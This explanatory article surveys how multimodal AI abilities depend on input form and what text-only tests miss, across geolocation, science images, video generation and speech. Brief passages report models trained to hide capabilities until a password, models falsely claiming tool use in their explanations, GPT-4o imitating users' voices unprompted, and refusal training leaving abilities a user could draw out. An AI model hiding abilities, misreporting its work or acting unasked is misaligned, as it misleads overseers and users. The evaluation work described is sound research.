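# AI capabilities that depend on the form of the input, and what text-only evaluations miss

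## What does it mean for an ability to depend on the form of the input?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. Many current models are multimodal, which means that they also accept images, sound or video, though most still answer in text. Text, images, sound and video are each called a modality. A model's success at a task can depend on the modality in which the task is presented. For example, a model may solve a typed algebra problem but fail on a photograph of the same problem. It may also be able to identify the city in a photograph, a skill that a typed test would not reveal.

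Much of what people know about these models comes from text-only evaluations, in which the model receives only typed text. These evaluations give an incomplete account of any ability that depends on the form of the input. How they go wrong depends on why the form matters, and it matters partly because of how an image or a recording enters the model.

### How an image or a recording enters the model

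A language model computes on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than on letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Many layers of computation then transform these vectors, and the model uses the result to pick the next token. A picture therefore has to become a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a token's vector, before the model can process it.

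In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) describe the common way to give a language model a picture, which they call an "adapter" architecture. Software cuts the picture into small square patches. An encoder, which is a separate neural network already trained on images, turns the patches into vectors. A projection, often a single matrix multiplication, then converts those vectors to the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes the picture's vectors and the typed question's vectors as one sequence. If x is the picture, E the encoder and P the projection, the language model receives P(E(x)) rather than x.

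Models process sound in a similar way, but split it into short time windows, called frames, instead of patches. Developers often reuse the audio encoder from a speech recogniser such as Whisper. Such an encoder learned to keep the information that helps transcribe words, so it may keep less about the speaker's mood.

Some developers have recently dropped the separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small. Gemma-4 12B multiplies each patch of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix to get a vector of 3,840 numbers, and it does the same with each 40-millisecond window of audio. At that rate, a picture of 960 by 960 pixels would fill 400 positions in the sequence. A minute of speech would fill 1,500, while a typed transcript of it might fill about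 200. The language model therefore receives very different input from speech than from text, even when the words are identical.

### Transcribing first, or training on everything together

A developer can also build a voice system in which the language model receives no sound. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, describes a "chained" pipeline in which one component turns speech into text, a text agent writes the reply, and a third component reads it aloud. The guide recommends this design when the programmer wants to inspect or change the text between stages. Because the text agent receives only the words, it can't detect a sigh or a second voice in the room.

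The same guide describes two other designs. In one, a single model interprets the audio, decides what to do and answers in speech. In the other, a live model handles the conversation and hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. All three seem like a voice assistant to a caller, so anyone who tests one needs to know which design it uses.

The single-model design has been in wide use since 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described one neural network trained end-to-end on text, vision and audio. Researchers sort such models by how early the modalities are combined, which they call fusion. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a finished language model with encoders attached through a shallow projection. It uses "mid-fusion" for separate encoders that feed a backbone that processes the modalities jointly, and "early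 fusion" for one network that maps every modality into a shared space from the start.

Papers apply these labels differently. An and colleagues classify Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as mid-fusion, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) cites Qwen3-VL as late fusion and K2.5 as early. They differ partly because the labels combine two separate questions: whether the model has its own image encoder, and whether its language model was trained on images from the start or only afterwards. Gemma-3, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues study, has a pretrained image encoder, and its language model was trained on images from the start. Qwen2-VL also has an image encoder, but its language model was first trained only on text.

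Training on all modalities together does not make them equal either. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on alternating images and text. In this recipe, the model learns by predicting the next token, and only its errors on text tokens count. Training therefore rewards extracting whatever in an image helps predict the neighbouring words, and little else. Nikankin and colleagues note that the gap between text and image performance persists even in models whose language part was trained on both from scratch.

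### Visible capability and elicitation

A test score records what a model did under particular conditions. A model's visible capability is what it does with the inputs and prompts people have tried, while its underlying ability is what it could do under the best conditions anyone could arrange. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) makes much the same distinction between capability, "what models can reconstruct under targeted elicitation", and expression, what they produce under standard conditions.

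Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, input formats, tools or further training. The British government's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts
- access to tools such as a command line or the internet
- generating many answers and keeping the best
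- software that guides the model through repeated attempts
- several copies of the model that criticise one another

The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. The Institute does not present the list as complete, but none of the five entries changes the modality of the input.

Suppose testers try a set of conditions C, and s(c) is the model's score under condition c. The model's visible capability is then the maximum of s(c) over C. Adding a condition, such as presenting the same task as a picture, can raise that maximum but cannot lower it. A low score on typed input is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, however, so a tester should confirm it on fresh questions. Further training is a harder case because, beyond some amount, it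 teaches the model a new skill instead of bringing out an old one, and nobody has a sharp test for where that happens.

A model can have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. *The Elicitation Game* describes models deliberately trained to hide a capability until the prompt contains a password. It also notes that people have found latent capabilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release. A photograph or a special notation could have the same effect as a password without anyone having planned it.

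*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't say how the testers elicited them. The settings it finds missing from published papers include reasoning modes, tools and prompt design. Papers should also report the modality of the input.

### Missing information and changed format

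The form of an input can matter because the signal carries information that the text version lacks. We call this information dependence. For example, a friend might leave a voice message saying "Yes, I'm fine" in a shaking voice. The transcript doesn't record the shaking, so neither a person nor a machine could judge the friend's mood from it.

An ability can also depend on the form of the input when the information stays the same, which is format dependence. For example, a typed list and a line plot of a household's twelve monthly electricity readings both show which month was highest, but a model may answer correctly from one and not the other. Format dependence can also occur within typed text, including structured input, which is data in a fixed notation or layout, such as a table, a number series or a chemical formula string. A model may do better with a chess game in one notation than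 in another.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the distinction a mathematical form for speech. Let A be the recording, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to the task. The mutual information I(A; Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. Billa defines the acoustic surplus as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y).

Suppose the friend is equally likely to be well or unwell, says the same words in both cases, and has a voice that always reveals which. The recording then supplies one bit about the friend's state and the transcript supplies none, so the surplus is one bit. If the question is which words the friend used, an accurate transcript answers it completely and the surplus is zero. The surplus therefore depends on the question as well as the recording. Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the surplus is close to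 zero, as in sorting news items by topic. Tasks such as recognising sarcasm are text-insufficient, because the answer depends on pitch, rhythm and stress that a transcript leaves out.

Billa hypothesizes that, on text-sufficient tasks, a speech model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, as a pipeline that transcribes the speech and passes the text to the same language model. That follows only if the speech model recovers the words and then uses them just as it would use typed words. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from a signal, not what a particular model does extract. An ability depends on format when the model's scores differ between speech and text even though the speech carries no more information about the answer than the transcript does.

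Whether converting an input to text loses information or only changes its format also depends on what the text includes. A transcriber could add "voice shaking" in brackets. Typing out the colour value of every pixel in a photograph would preserve the whole picture, though in a form that nobody would normally use. When people say that text cannot carry something, they usually mean that the text people ordinarily write does not include it.

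### The modality gap

Measuring format dependence requires matched items, which are versions of one question that carry the same information in different modalities. The modality gap is the model's accuracy on these items in one modality minus its accuracy in the other. If the gap is calculated as text accuracy minus image or audio accuracy, a positive gap means the model does better with text, and a negative gap means it does better with images or audio.

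Suppose a model is given 100 questions, each in a typed and an image version. It gets 80 right when they are typed and 65 right as images, a gap of +15 percentage points. Because the items are matched, a tester can also compare the results question by question. The model might have solved 60 questions both ways, 20 only when typed and 5 only as images. The gap is then (20 − 5)/100, and the model solved 85 questions in at least one form, more than either score. Even with a gap of zero, there might be ten questions that the model solves only as text and ten that it solves only as images.

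The gap means little unless the questions in each form are closely matched. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) also subtracts image accuracy from text accuracy, using questions from the American licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators. But its 136 questions with figures are not versions of its 561 text questions, so the result mixes the effect of modality with any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

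Even paired questions differ in how closely their two versions match. The strictest pairs use rendered text, an image of the written question with every word unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues give models sums such as "56 + 14" either as typed text or as an image of the sum on a white background. In another of their tasks, the model must state a fact about a landmark, which the text version names and the image version shows. The image version also requires the model to recognise the landmark, so a gap in scores may come from recognition alone. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces individual concepts in a typed question with pictures of them, and uses rendered text as a check.

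Photographs are even harder to match with text, because someone has to write the description. A writer who knows the question may include the answer, and one who does not may leave out a detail needed to answer it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) therefore separately analyses 390 descriptions written without access to the question and 110 "question-repaired" ones.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often do worse when the same text arrives as an image, but sometimes do better with the image when the pages come from real documents. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) points out that current frontier models have no text-only counterparts to compare them with, so the practical way to look for the cause of these differences is to compare forms of input within one model.

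### How a text-only evaluation fails

A text-only evaluation cannot test an ability that depends on information missing from the text. For example, a model gets no score, rather than a low one, for working out where a street photo was taken. A reader of the results may not notice that the ability was never tested.

A written description of the street doesn't test whether a model can pick out clues such as traffic on the left or signs in two languages, because the writer has already done so. The model only has to reason from them. The description is still useful as a comparison, which testers call a transcript control. Attaching a picture doesn't guarantee that the question needs it, so careful testers also measure the score without the picture, called a blind baseline.

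Converting a text test into another modality does not help much here either. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used a voice synthesiser to turn typed test questions into speech. This shows whether the model can answer the same questions in a different format, but none of them depends on how a speaker sounds, because they were written for a text test. OpenAI acknowledged that such a test may miss differences in intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Typed tests also miss errors in combining signals. *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that process each modality correctly but fail to combine them into a coherent answer.

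Format dependence is easy to miss because a text test still produces a score, even though that score may be wrong for the form in which people will use the model. A typed test overstates the skill of a model that handles images badly if its users mostly send screenshots, and it understates the skill of a model that finds a pattern in a plot but misses it in a column of figures. Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that wants to automate the processing of photographed invoices should worry about a typed score that is too high. An institute screening for dangerous abilities should worry more about one that is too low, because a user might draw out an ability the test missed simply by attaching a picture.

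## What can models do with images that a text test cannot ask for?

Working out where someone took a street photo, the earlier example of an ability that typed tests miss, is known as geolocation.

### Locating a photograph

Cameras often record where a photograph was taken in the file's metadata. Researchers usually remove this metadata before a test, so that a model has only the visible scene to work from. Signs, building styles, vegetation and utility poles all help narrow down the location.

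Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a global test from 1,000 of the world's most populous cities. They picked random points within 10 km of each city's centre and joined Google Street View images facing four directions into one panorama. They tested models on a random sample of 300 panoramas, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, placing 49% of them within 1 km of the correct location and 81.7% within 25 km. Its median error was therefore just over 1 km, but its mean error was 141 km because a few guesses were very far off.

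Zhang and Cheng attribute this pattern to "decisive evidence", such as a station name that can lead a model to the exact street. If a model sees only Spanish colonial architecture, it may have to choose between Mexico City, Lima and Madrid, and a wrong choice puts it on the wrong continent. They had Gemini write out its reasoning and used a second model to sort the clues Gemini mentioned. Building style came up in 97% of cases, but the guesses were most accurate when Gemini mentioned stations, bus stops or airports, and next most accurate when it mentioned written text. In one Jakarta panorama, it cited the word "Gambir", the Indonesian railway company's initials and the National Monument in the distance.

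This analysis depends on the model's account of how it reached its answer. Zhang and Cheng write that Gemini also checks its guesses against Google Maps and Street View. If it did, the score partly measures skill at searching the collection that supplied the test images. But Gemini's account may describe checks it never made. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) lists false claims of tool use among the main errors in models' explanations of where a photograph was taken.

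The choice of places also affects the score, so a claim that a model can locate photographs "to within a kilometre" means little without a description of the photographs. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 street-view images from South Korea. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, but it placed only 15.9% of the images within 1 km of their true location, a third of its rate on Zhang and Cheng's global panoramas. KoreaGEO gives equal weight to Seoul, its satellite cities, other large cities, and a group of smaller towns and rural counties. Models often mistook the satellite cities and regional centres for Seoul. Zhang and Cheng's panoramas came from big cities and showed the view in every direction, so they probably offered more decisive clues.

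Whether the models beat people depends on how skilled the people are. *GeoAgent* (2026) compares them with six undergraduate volunteers. The best volunteer's guesses were 1,720 km out on average and named the right country 46.8% of the time, and both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash did much better. Talreja and colleagues recruited three top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people locate Street View scenes. One of them, the 2025 world champion, named the right country in 97.3% of scenes, and the other two did so in 96.7% and 90.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, managed 91.2%. Each expert answered only part of the set of 500 scenes, so the comparison is rough, but the best model was clearly close to expert level.

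Experts and models may owe some of this success to Street View itself. The GeoGuessr players used clues that a phone photograph doesn't contain, such as the appearance of the camera car, the quality of Google's camera and which places Google has covered.

For that reason, tests on personal photographs are more informative about privacy. According to Zhang and Cheng, *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 private selfies collected from the internet, and o3 located them much more accurately than non-experts did. The sample was small, and some of the selfies, or the web pages around them, may have been in o3's training data. The current version of the study describes a cleaner set of 500 photographs, mostly from California. The researchers posed more than 100 selfies and other scenes for it, with different angles and partly hidden faces. They also collected 50 Street View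 images from other states to check that the results did not depend on California. *Not Where You Think* (2026) excludes famous landmarks and other obvious giveaways from its test set, and reasoning models could still infer the locations of ordinary images.

Tools improve this ability only slightly for a strong model. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rates how hard a picture is to locate, crops useful details from it and submits the picture itself to a reverse image search. The agent improved on o3 alone by about 3 to 5%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that the search built into o3 and GPT-4o loses much of the visual detail because it first turns the clues into text queries.

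When images carried a visible watermark saying that geolocation was not allowed, both the plain models and the agent mostly declined to guess. The watermark made the models less willing to answer but did not affect their ability to recognise a street. A tester who counted those refusals as failures would underestimate what the models could do for someone who cropped the watermark out.

### Seeing a clue and knowing what it means

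To work out where a photograph was taken, a model has to notice a clue and know where in the world such clues occur. Talreja and colleagues give the example of a short roadside bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, a design that points to Austria or the former Yugoslavia. A typed question could test whether a model knows where these bollards are found, but not whether it would notice one in a photograph.

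Wang and colleagues' experiment helps to separate the two. They gave each model the same Korean images in three ways: alone, with a caption like an everyday social media post, and with a caption that revealed the location or somewhere near it, as a "check-in" post does. The table shows how often three of the models guessed within a given distance of the true location.

| Model and distance | Image alone | With everyday caption | With location caption |
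|---|---|---|---|
| o3, within 1 km | 9.9% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| o3, within 20 km | 38.2% | 44.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o, within 1 km | 7.6% | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, within 20 km | 37.7% | 38.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, within 1 km | 15.9% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, within 20 km | 42.2% | 46.5% | 98.0% |

Everyday captions made little difference, and at 1 km GPT-4o did slightly worse with them. Location captions raised accuracy sharply. Given a place name or something close to it, o3 nearly always came within 20 km, so it evidently knew where places in Korea are. With the image alone, its main difficulty was identifying the place shown. If recognising a scene would have helped o3 as much as reading a location caption, it recognised at most 38.2/96.5, or about 40%, of the images well enough to place them within 20 km.

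No model received a caption without its image, so the experiment can't show how much the image added to the caption. The prompts also differed slightly, because models had to explain their reasoning in the first two conditions but not in the third. A transcript control that listed the visible clues without any place names would help. If a model did as well from that list as from the photograph, it was already finding the clues in the photograph, and any remaining errors would come from its knowledge or reasoning.

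Geolocation therefore depends on both visual perception and stored knowledge. The knowledge about bollards, railway companies and Korean districts could have come largely from text. But a model that has all of this knowledge and perceives images poorly will fail, and a typed geography test would not reveal that weakness.

Models' explanations don't reliably show how much they see, either. Talreja and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched an expert's. As a baseline, they told a language model the city and country, showed it no image, and had it invent a list of visual clues. The invented lists scored 18.1. Two small open models that did see the images, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, scored only 22.4 and 24.0, though they named the right country in 64.4% and 58.4% of scenes. They must have used something in the images to do so, but their explanations largely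 listed what one would expect to find in the country they had picked. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models, at 43.7, while the experts averaged 56.7 when compared with one another.

Text in the prompt can also mislead a model. *GeoContext* (2026) reports that models confirm users' false claims about where a photograph was taken. If a tester names a place in the prompt, the model's answer may therefore reflect its tendency to agree more than its ability to interpret the image.

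### Scientific and professional images

Biologists also often have to interpret experimental images that mean little without specialist knowledge. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues created VIALS, a set of 161 questions about life-science images such as gels, microscope images, maps of plasmids (rings of DNA), and plots of cell measurements. They chose the kinds of images scientists handle in their work rather than polished textbook figures. They concluded that leading models could not interpret the images accurately, and attributed this to gaps in the models' knowledge and visual reasoning.

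Later models have done better, with the help of tools. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published its own version, described in *VIALS-AA* (2026). Models could run code and inspect the images, and a task counted as solved only if the model answered it correctly on all three attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 of the 161 tasks (64%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 101.

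The strict rule strongly affects the ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each got about three-quarters of the tasks right at least once, but Kimi got only 45% right all three times, compared with 63% for Astra. Each model failed about a quarter of the tasks every time, while Kimi was inconsistent on roughly 30% and Astra on only 12%. Kimi's failures clustered on particular images, and more attempts at those might not have helped. If its errors had been spread evenly over the tasks, a 45% chance of three right answers would imply a 77% chance of getting any one answer right, and it would have solved nearly 99% of tasks at least once instead of about three-quarters.

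Models can use the same picture in very different ways. In one task, the picture shows a gel in which an electric field has separated a mixture of proteins by weight. A scale of known weights runs up the side, and the model has to estimate the weight of the protein at spot 22. GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold, looked again and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the positions of the scale marks in pixels, drew reference lines, and calculated that the spot lay at about 48.7 kilodaltons and the printed label "22" at about 53. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons, apparently because it measured from the label and its arrow and missed the faint spot.

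Claude's method turned part of the visual problem into a numerical one. Once code has found the heights of the spot and the marks on the scale, the rest is arithmetic that a text test could include. A model that does not accept images can use code in the same way. It can't look at an enlargement, but it can have a program read the pixel values, find dark regions or recognise printed text, and then reason about the output. A good score from such a model would show that the complete system can extract the answer from an image file, but not whether the language model can see. Interpreting a score on a visual test therefore requires knowing which tools the model had.

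More inspection did not reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. Grok's mistake suggests that measuring exactly doesn't help when a model measures the wrong thing.

Professional work usually involves several images and ends in a document. Artificial Analysis ran a benchmark of such work, designed by Google DeepMind, and described it in *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026). It has 200 private tasks from ten industries. A model receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and has to produce a report, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a marked-up image. The model has up to 250 turns and can search the web and run code.

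Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 57%. Experts wrote about 70 criteria for each task, with different weights, and divided them into basic checks and harder ones. The score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that a model's work met, not the share of tasks it completed. A report could meet more than half of the harder criteria and still contain an error that made it useless to an engineer.

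The score also reflects skills other than vision. No model scored above 52% on tasks that ended in a Word document or a plain text file, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in writing up the results. Artificial Analysis states that the tasks require the visual files, but it does not report scores with the files removed. The benchmark does measure whether a model can keep track of visual details through a long piece of work, which neither a text-only test nor a single question about a picture would show.

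### Image in, video out

In the tests so far, the model answers mainly in words, numbers or documents, but a video generator can answer by changing the picture. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google DeepMind's Veo 3 an image and a typed instruction. Veo 3 used the image as the first frame of an eight-second video and generated the rest. To find the outlines of objects, for example, the researchers asked for a video in which the edges turned black and everything else faded away.

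"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports a first survey of 62 tasks given to Veo 3, a model that generates video. The researchers did no training for the individual tasks, and they believe nobody had explicitly trained Veo 3 for any of the standard image-processing tasks they tried, except removing noise from images. They generated twelve videos for each task and judged for themselves which had succeeded. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred image in all twelve videos and drew the edges correctly in eleven. It coloured in the separate objects of a scene (segmentation) in four, guided a mouse through a maze to some cheese in two, and added colour to a black-and-white image in one. A single success in twelve shows that the model can sometimes produce the right video, but not that it can do so reliably or with a different image.

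Larger tests on seven tasks allowed up to ten attempts. On 50 photographs, Veo 3's best edge drawings scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. The segmentation score was the area shared by the model's shape and the correct shape, divided by the total area they cover together. Veo 3 scored 0.74 on 50 easy images with one to three large objects. This figure uses the best frame from ten videos, which a tester can identify only by knowing the right answer. The score fell to 0.66 when the prompt specified a white background instead of a green one, possibly because so many videos use green screens.

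Mazes are different, because a user can check a solution without having it in advance. A program followed a red circle through each video and rejected any that crossed a wall. On mazes of five by five cells, Veo 3 produced at least one valid solution in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, and its predecessor Veo 2 did so for 14%. The ten attempts matter a great deal here. If every attempt at every maze succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

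1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

and this reaches 78% when p is only 14%. If some mazes are easier than others, the average success rate for a single attempt must be higher than that, but the 78% alone doesn't tell us how much higher.

In the same experiment, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the mazes either as images or as typed grids in which # stood for a wall. It had to answer in text, with a list of coordinates. With typed grids it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on nine-by-nine ones, and with images it generally struggled. A text-only evaluation would have shown that Gemini could solve small mazes, but would have missed that it had trouble with images and that Veo 3 could solve larger mazes by drawing.

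Veo 3 may not have done all of this alone. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the simple Sudoku puzzles in their survey. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and found that it could not reliably solve the mazes, a robot navigation task or the symmetry puzzles from the images. The rewriter is therefore less likely to have supplied those answers, but the results still come from the combined system.

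The wording of the instruction also affected results. In the symmetry puzzles, Veo 3 had to complete a coloured pattern so that the right half mirrored the left. With random patterns, its success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4% to 68% across ten phrasings. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what the model can do. On some tasks, though, taking the most common answer from several attempts lowered the score. When a picture showed an object rotating or flipping and Veo 3 had to apply the same change to another object, it scored below chance, and even lower with this method. It tended to turn the object around the wrong axis, so the most common answer often repeated that mistake.

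### Can video models reason reliably?

A month later, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much less favourable results. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in twelve categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Each model generated six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Veo 3 averaged 1.45 overall, and OpenAI's Sora 2, the best of the six models, averaged 1.72. Veo 3's highest average was 2.26, for keeping the video focused on the right objects, and its lowest was 0.54, for following the instructions.

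In the detailed examples, Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches, fold a simple shape and point out a large object. On long routes with many branches, it took wrong turns or jumped from place to place. It altered charts it was supposed to read and distorted medical images when asked only to zoom in. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable as standalone zero-shot reasoners".

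The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues chose their prompts carefully and mostly reported whether any of several attempts worked, while Guo and colleagues averaged over all attempts. A model that solves a maze once in six tries would count as capable in the first study and unreliable in the second. Some of the MME-CoF tasks are also awkward to do in video, such as answering a question about a table by zooming in on the right cell, and the grades include camera steadiness, which is not a measure of correctness. The average is the better guide for someone who wants to use a video model today, but the best of several attempts is more informative about what abilities such models might contain.

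Written instructions may also be a poor way to bring out those abilities. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) added worked examples to the prompts of two newer models, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, without retraining them. Each example showed an image or video with the correct result.

Nobody can be sure which tasks appeared in these models' training data, so the researchers invented one that almost certainly did not. It changes the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, which run from 0 to 255, by the rule

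new red = 255 − blue, new green = green, new blue = (red + 128) mod 256.

The rule changes a pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 30 to one with red 225, green 50 and blue 72. Every prompt described the whole rule in words. In almost every prompt layout, Omni 1.1 did no better on still images with this description alone than if it had left them unchanged. Adding one example reduced its error in 31 of 32 layouts.

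An ideal reader would have learned nothing new about the rule from the example, so the gain is a case of format dependence, here in the instructions rather than in the material to be processed. Examples that showed only a finished image, without the original, helped nearly as much, so the gain does not prove that Omni 1.1 worked out the rule. The model may partly have been copying the general look of the result.

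In another task, the models had to colour each surface in a video according to the direction it faced. Only the examples, not the written instruction, showed which colour stood for which direction. One example brought most of the improvement, as one would expect if the model could already judge the directions and only needed to learn the colour code.

Performance on reasoning tasks improved less consistently. With more examples, Omni 1.1 got better at mazes, while Seedance 2.5 got worse. Omni's improvement over the prompt without examples became statistically significant at five examples. On a collection of 50 visual reasoning tasks, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Extra examples sometimes hurt performance because the models mixed up the scenes in them, or because fitting more pictures into one frame left fewer pixels for the problem.

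## What does sound reveal, and what does speech cost?

A transcript usually leaves out things a recording can reveal, such as the shake in a friend's voice, who is speaking, where they grew up and whether they are calling from a train. Emphasis can also change what a sentence means. Stressing "I" in "I didn't take the money" implies that somebody else took it, while stressing "money" implies that the speaker took something else.

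However, when the words alone are enough to answer a question, a model given audio may do worse than one given text, because it first has to recover the words from the sound.

### Recognising a voice

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it treated the ability to identify people by voice as a privacy and surveillance risk. It trained the model to refuse such requests but still to name the source of a famous quotation. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when someone recites "four score and seven years ago", but should decline to identify a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Of the requests it should have answered, the early version handled 70% correctly and the released version 83%.

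These figures don't show how well GPT-4o could recognise a voice. The early version failed to refuse in 17% of cases, but OpenAI does not say whether it then named the right person. A model that could not tell voices apart and a model that could identify thousands of them could both refuse 98% of the time. The quotations don't help either, because the speaker can be identified from a transcript.

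To measure whether a model can recognize people by voice, a tester would need a version of the model without the refusal training, recordings of known people saying sentences that don't reveal who they are, and a list of candidate names. With ten candidates, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a score well above that would show recognition. The test matters because refusal training can leave an ability intact, just as the watermarks in the geolocation tests did, and someone who found a prompt that got around the refusals could still use it.

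OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o would refuse to guess traits that a speaker's voice can't establish, such as intelligence or religion, and answer cautiously about traits it might reveal, such as accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. This score combines refusals with cautious answers, so it doesn't show how often the model identified an accent correctly.

During testing, GPT-4o also occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI usually scored only the words of the model's spoken replies, which would not have revealed the imitation. It therefore built a separate classifier that checks the voice during the reply and stops the output if it doesn't match the approved one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. A tester who reads only transcripts can therefore miss unwanted behaviour in a model's speech, as well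 as abilities that depend on audio input.

OpenAI has since released newer voice models, and the 2024 figures don't apply to them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version as the default voice models for paying and free users. OpenAI writes that it trained both to respond safely. Both are "full-duplex", meaning they keep listening while they speak and decide from moment to moment whether to respond. They therefore have to recognise when nobody is asking them for anything, which typed questions don't test.

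### Replacing the sound with a transcript

*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 30 model configurations. The researchers generated 1,000 videos with Chinese or English speech, in which somebody may or may not be asking an assistant for help. The model must either write a useful reply or output a marker for silence.

Some of the videos come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the speaker is addressing the assistant or another person. Only one video in each pair calls for silence, but the five best configurations made the same decision about whether to reply to both videos in 71.1% of these pairs. They made this mistake in only 8.4% of the pairs in which a user withdrew a request.

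The researchers then replaced the sound with a timestamped transcript and left the picture unchanged. Of the 30 configurations, 21 improved. The weakest models did better with the transcript, middling ones did worse, and the strongest held steady or improved. Xin and colleagues suggest that the weakest models understand raw speech so poorly that a transcript helps them, while the middling ones lose more from the missing tone of voice, speaker identity and background sound. The strongest models all reason before they answer, which may help them work out the request from the transcript and the picture.

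A transcript therefore has two effects, which can cancel out:

change in score = gain from clearer words − loss from missing sound.

A model that scores the same with a transcript as with a recording may still have been using the sound, because the benefit of having the words as text can offset the loss of the sound. Xin and colleagues came closer to isolating that benefit by keeping the sound and adding the text of the request. This helped 27 of the 30 configurations, but the added text also identified which sentence was the request. Losing the sound might matter more in a phone call than in these videos, where a frown or a turned head can replace some of what the transcript omits.

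Models answer other questions better with the sound than with a transcript. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,016 questions for *MUSEBENCH* about the purpose of artistic choices in films, visual art, stage performances and games, such as why a director interrupts a scene with a long silence. They took the clips from video essays and removed the expert's narration. Each model received a clip with either the remaining sound or a transcript of that sound.

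Five models appear in both main sets of results, and all five scored 3.3 to 6.8 percentage points higher with sound. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 59.1% to 64.6%, while human experts scored 87.2%. The comparison is slightly inexact because Fan and colleagues counted only the valid items in each run, and these may differ between the two conditions.

Sound helped Gemini most with stage performances, where music and delivery carry much of the meaning. On questions with a single right answer, its score for performances rose from 65.6 to 77.0, on a scale where guessing earns zero and a perfect score is 100. Its score for games fell from 65.9 to 62.4, and three of the other four models also did worse on games with sound. Game clips often mix speech with music and effects, which may make a transcript easier to use than the audio, but these scores can't confirm this.

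Sound gives a much larger advantage when a test is about the sound itself. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MMSU, a set of natural recordings with questions that depend on acoustic cues. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, answered 80.1% correctly from speech and 49.0% from text. Phi-4-Multimodal, another small open model, scored 71.9% from speech and 47.5% from text. A text-only version of the test would have missed much of what both models could do.

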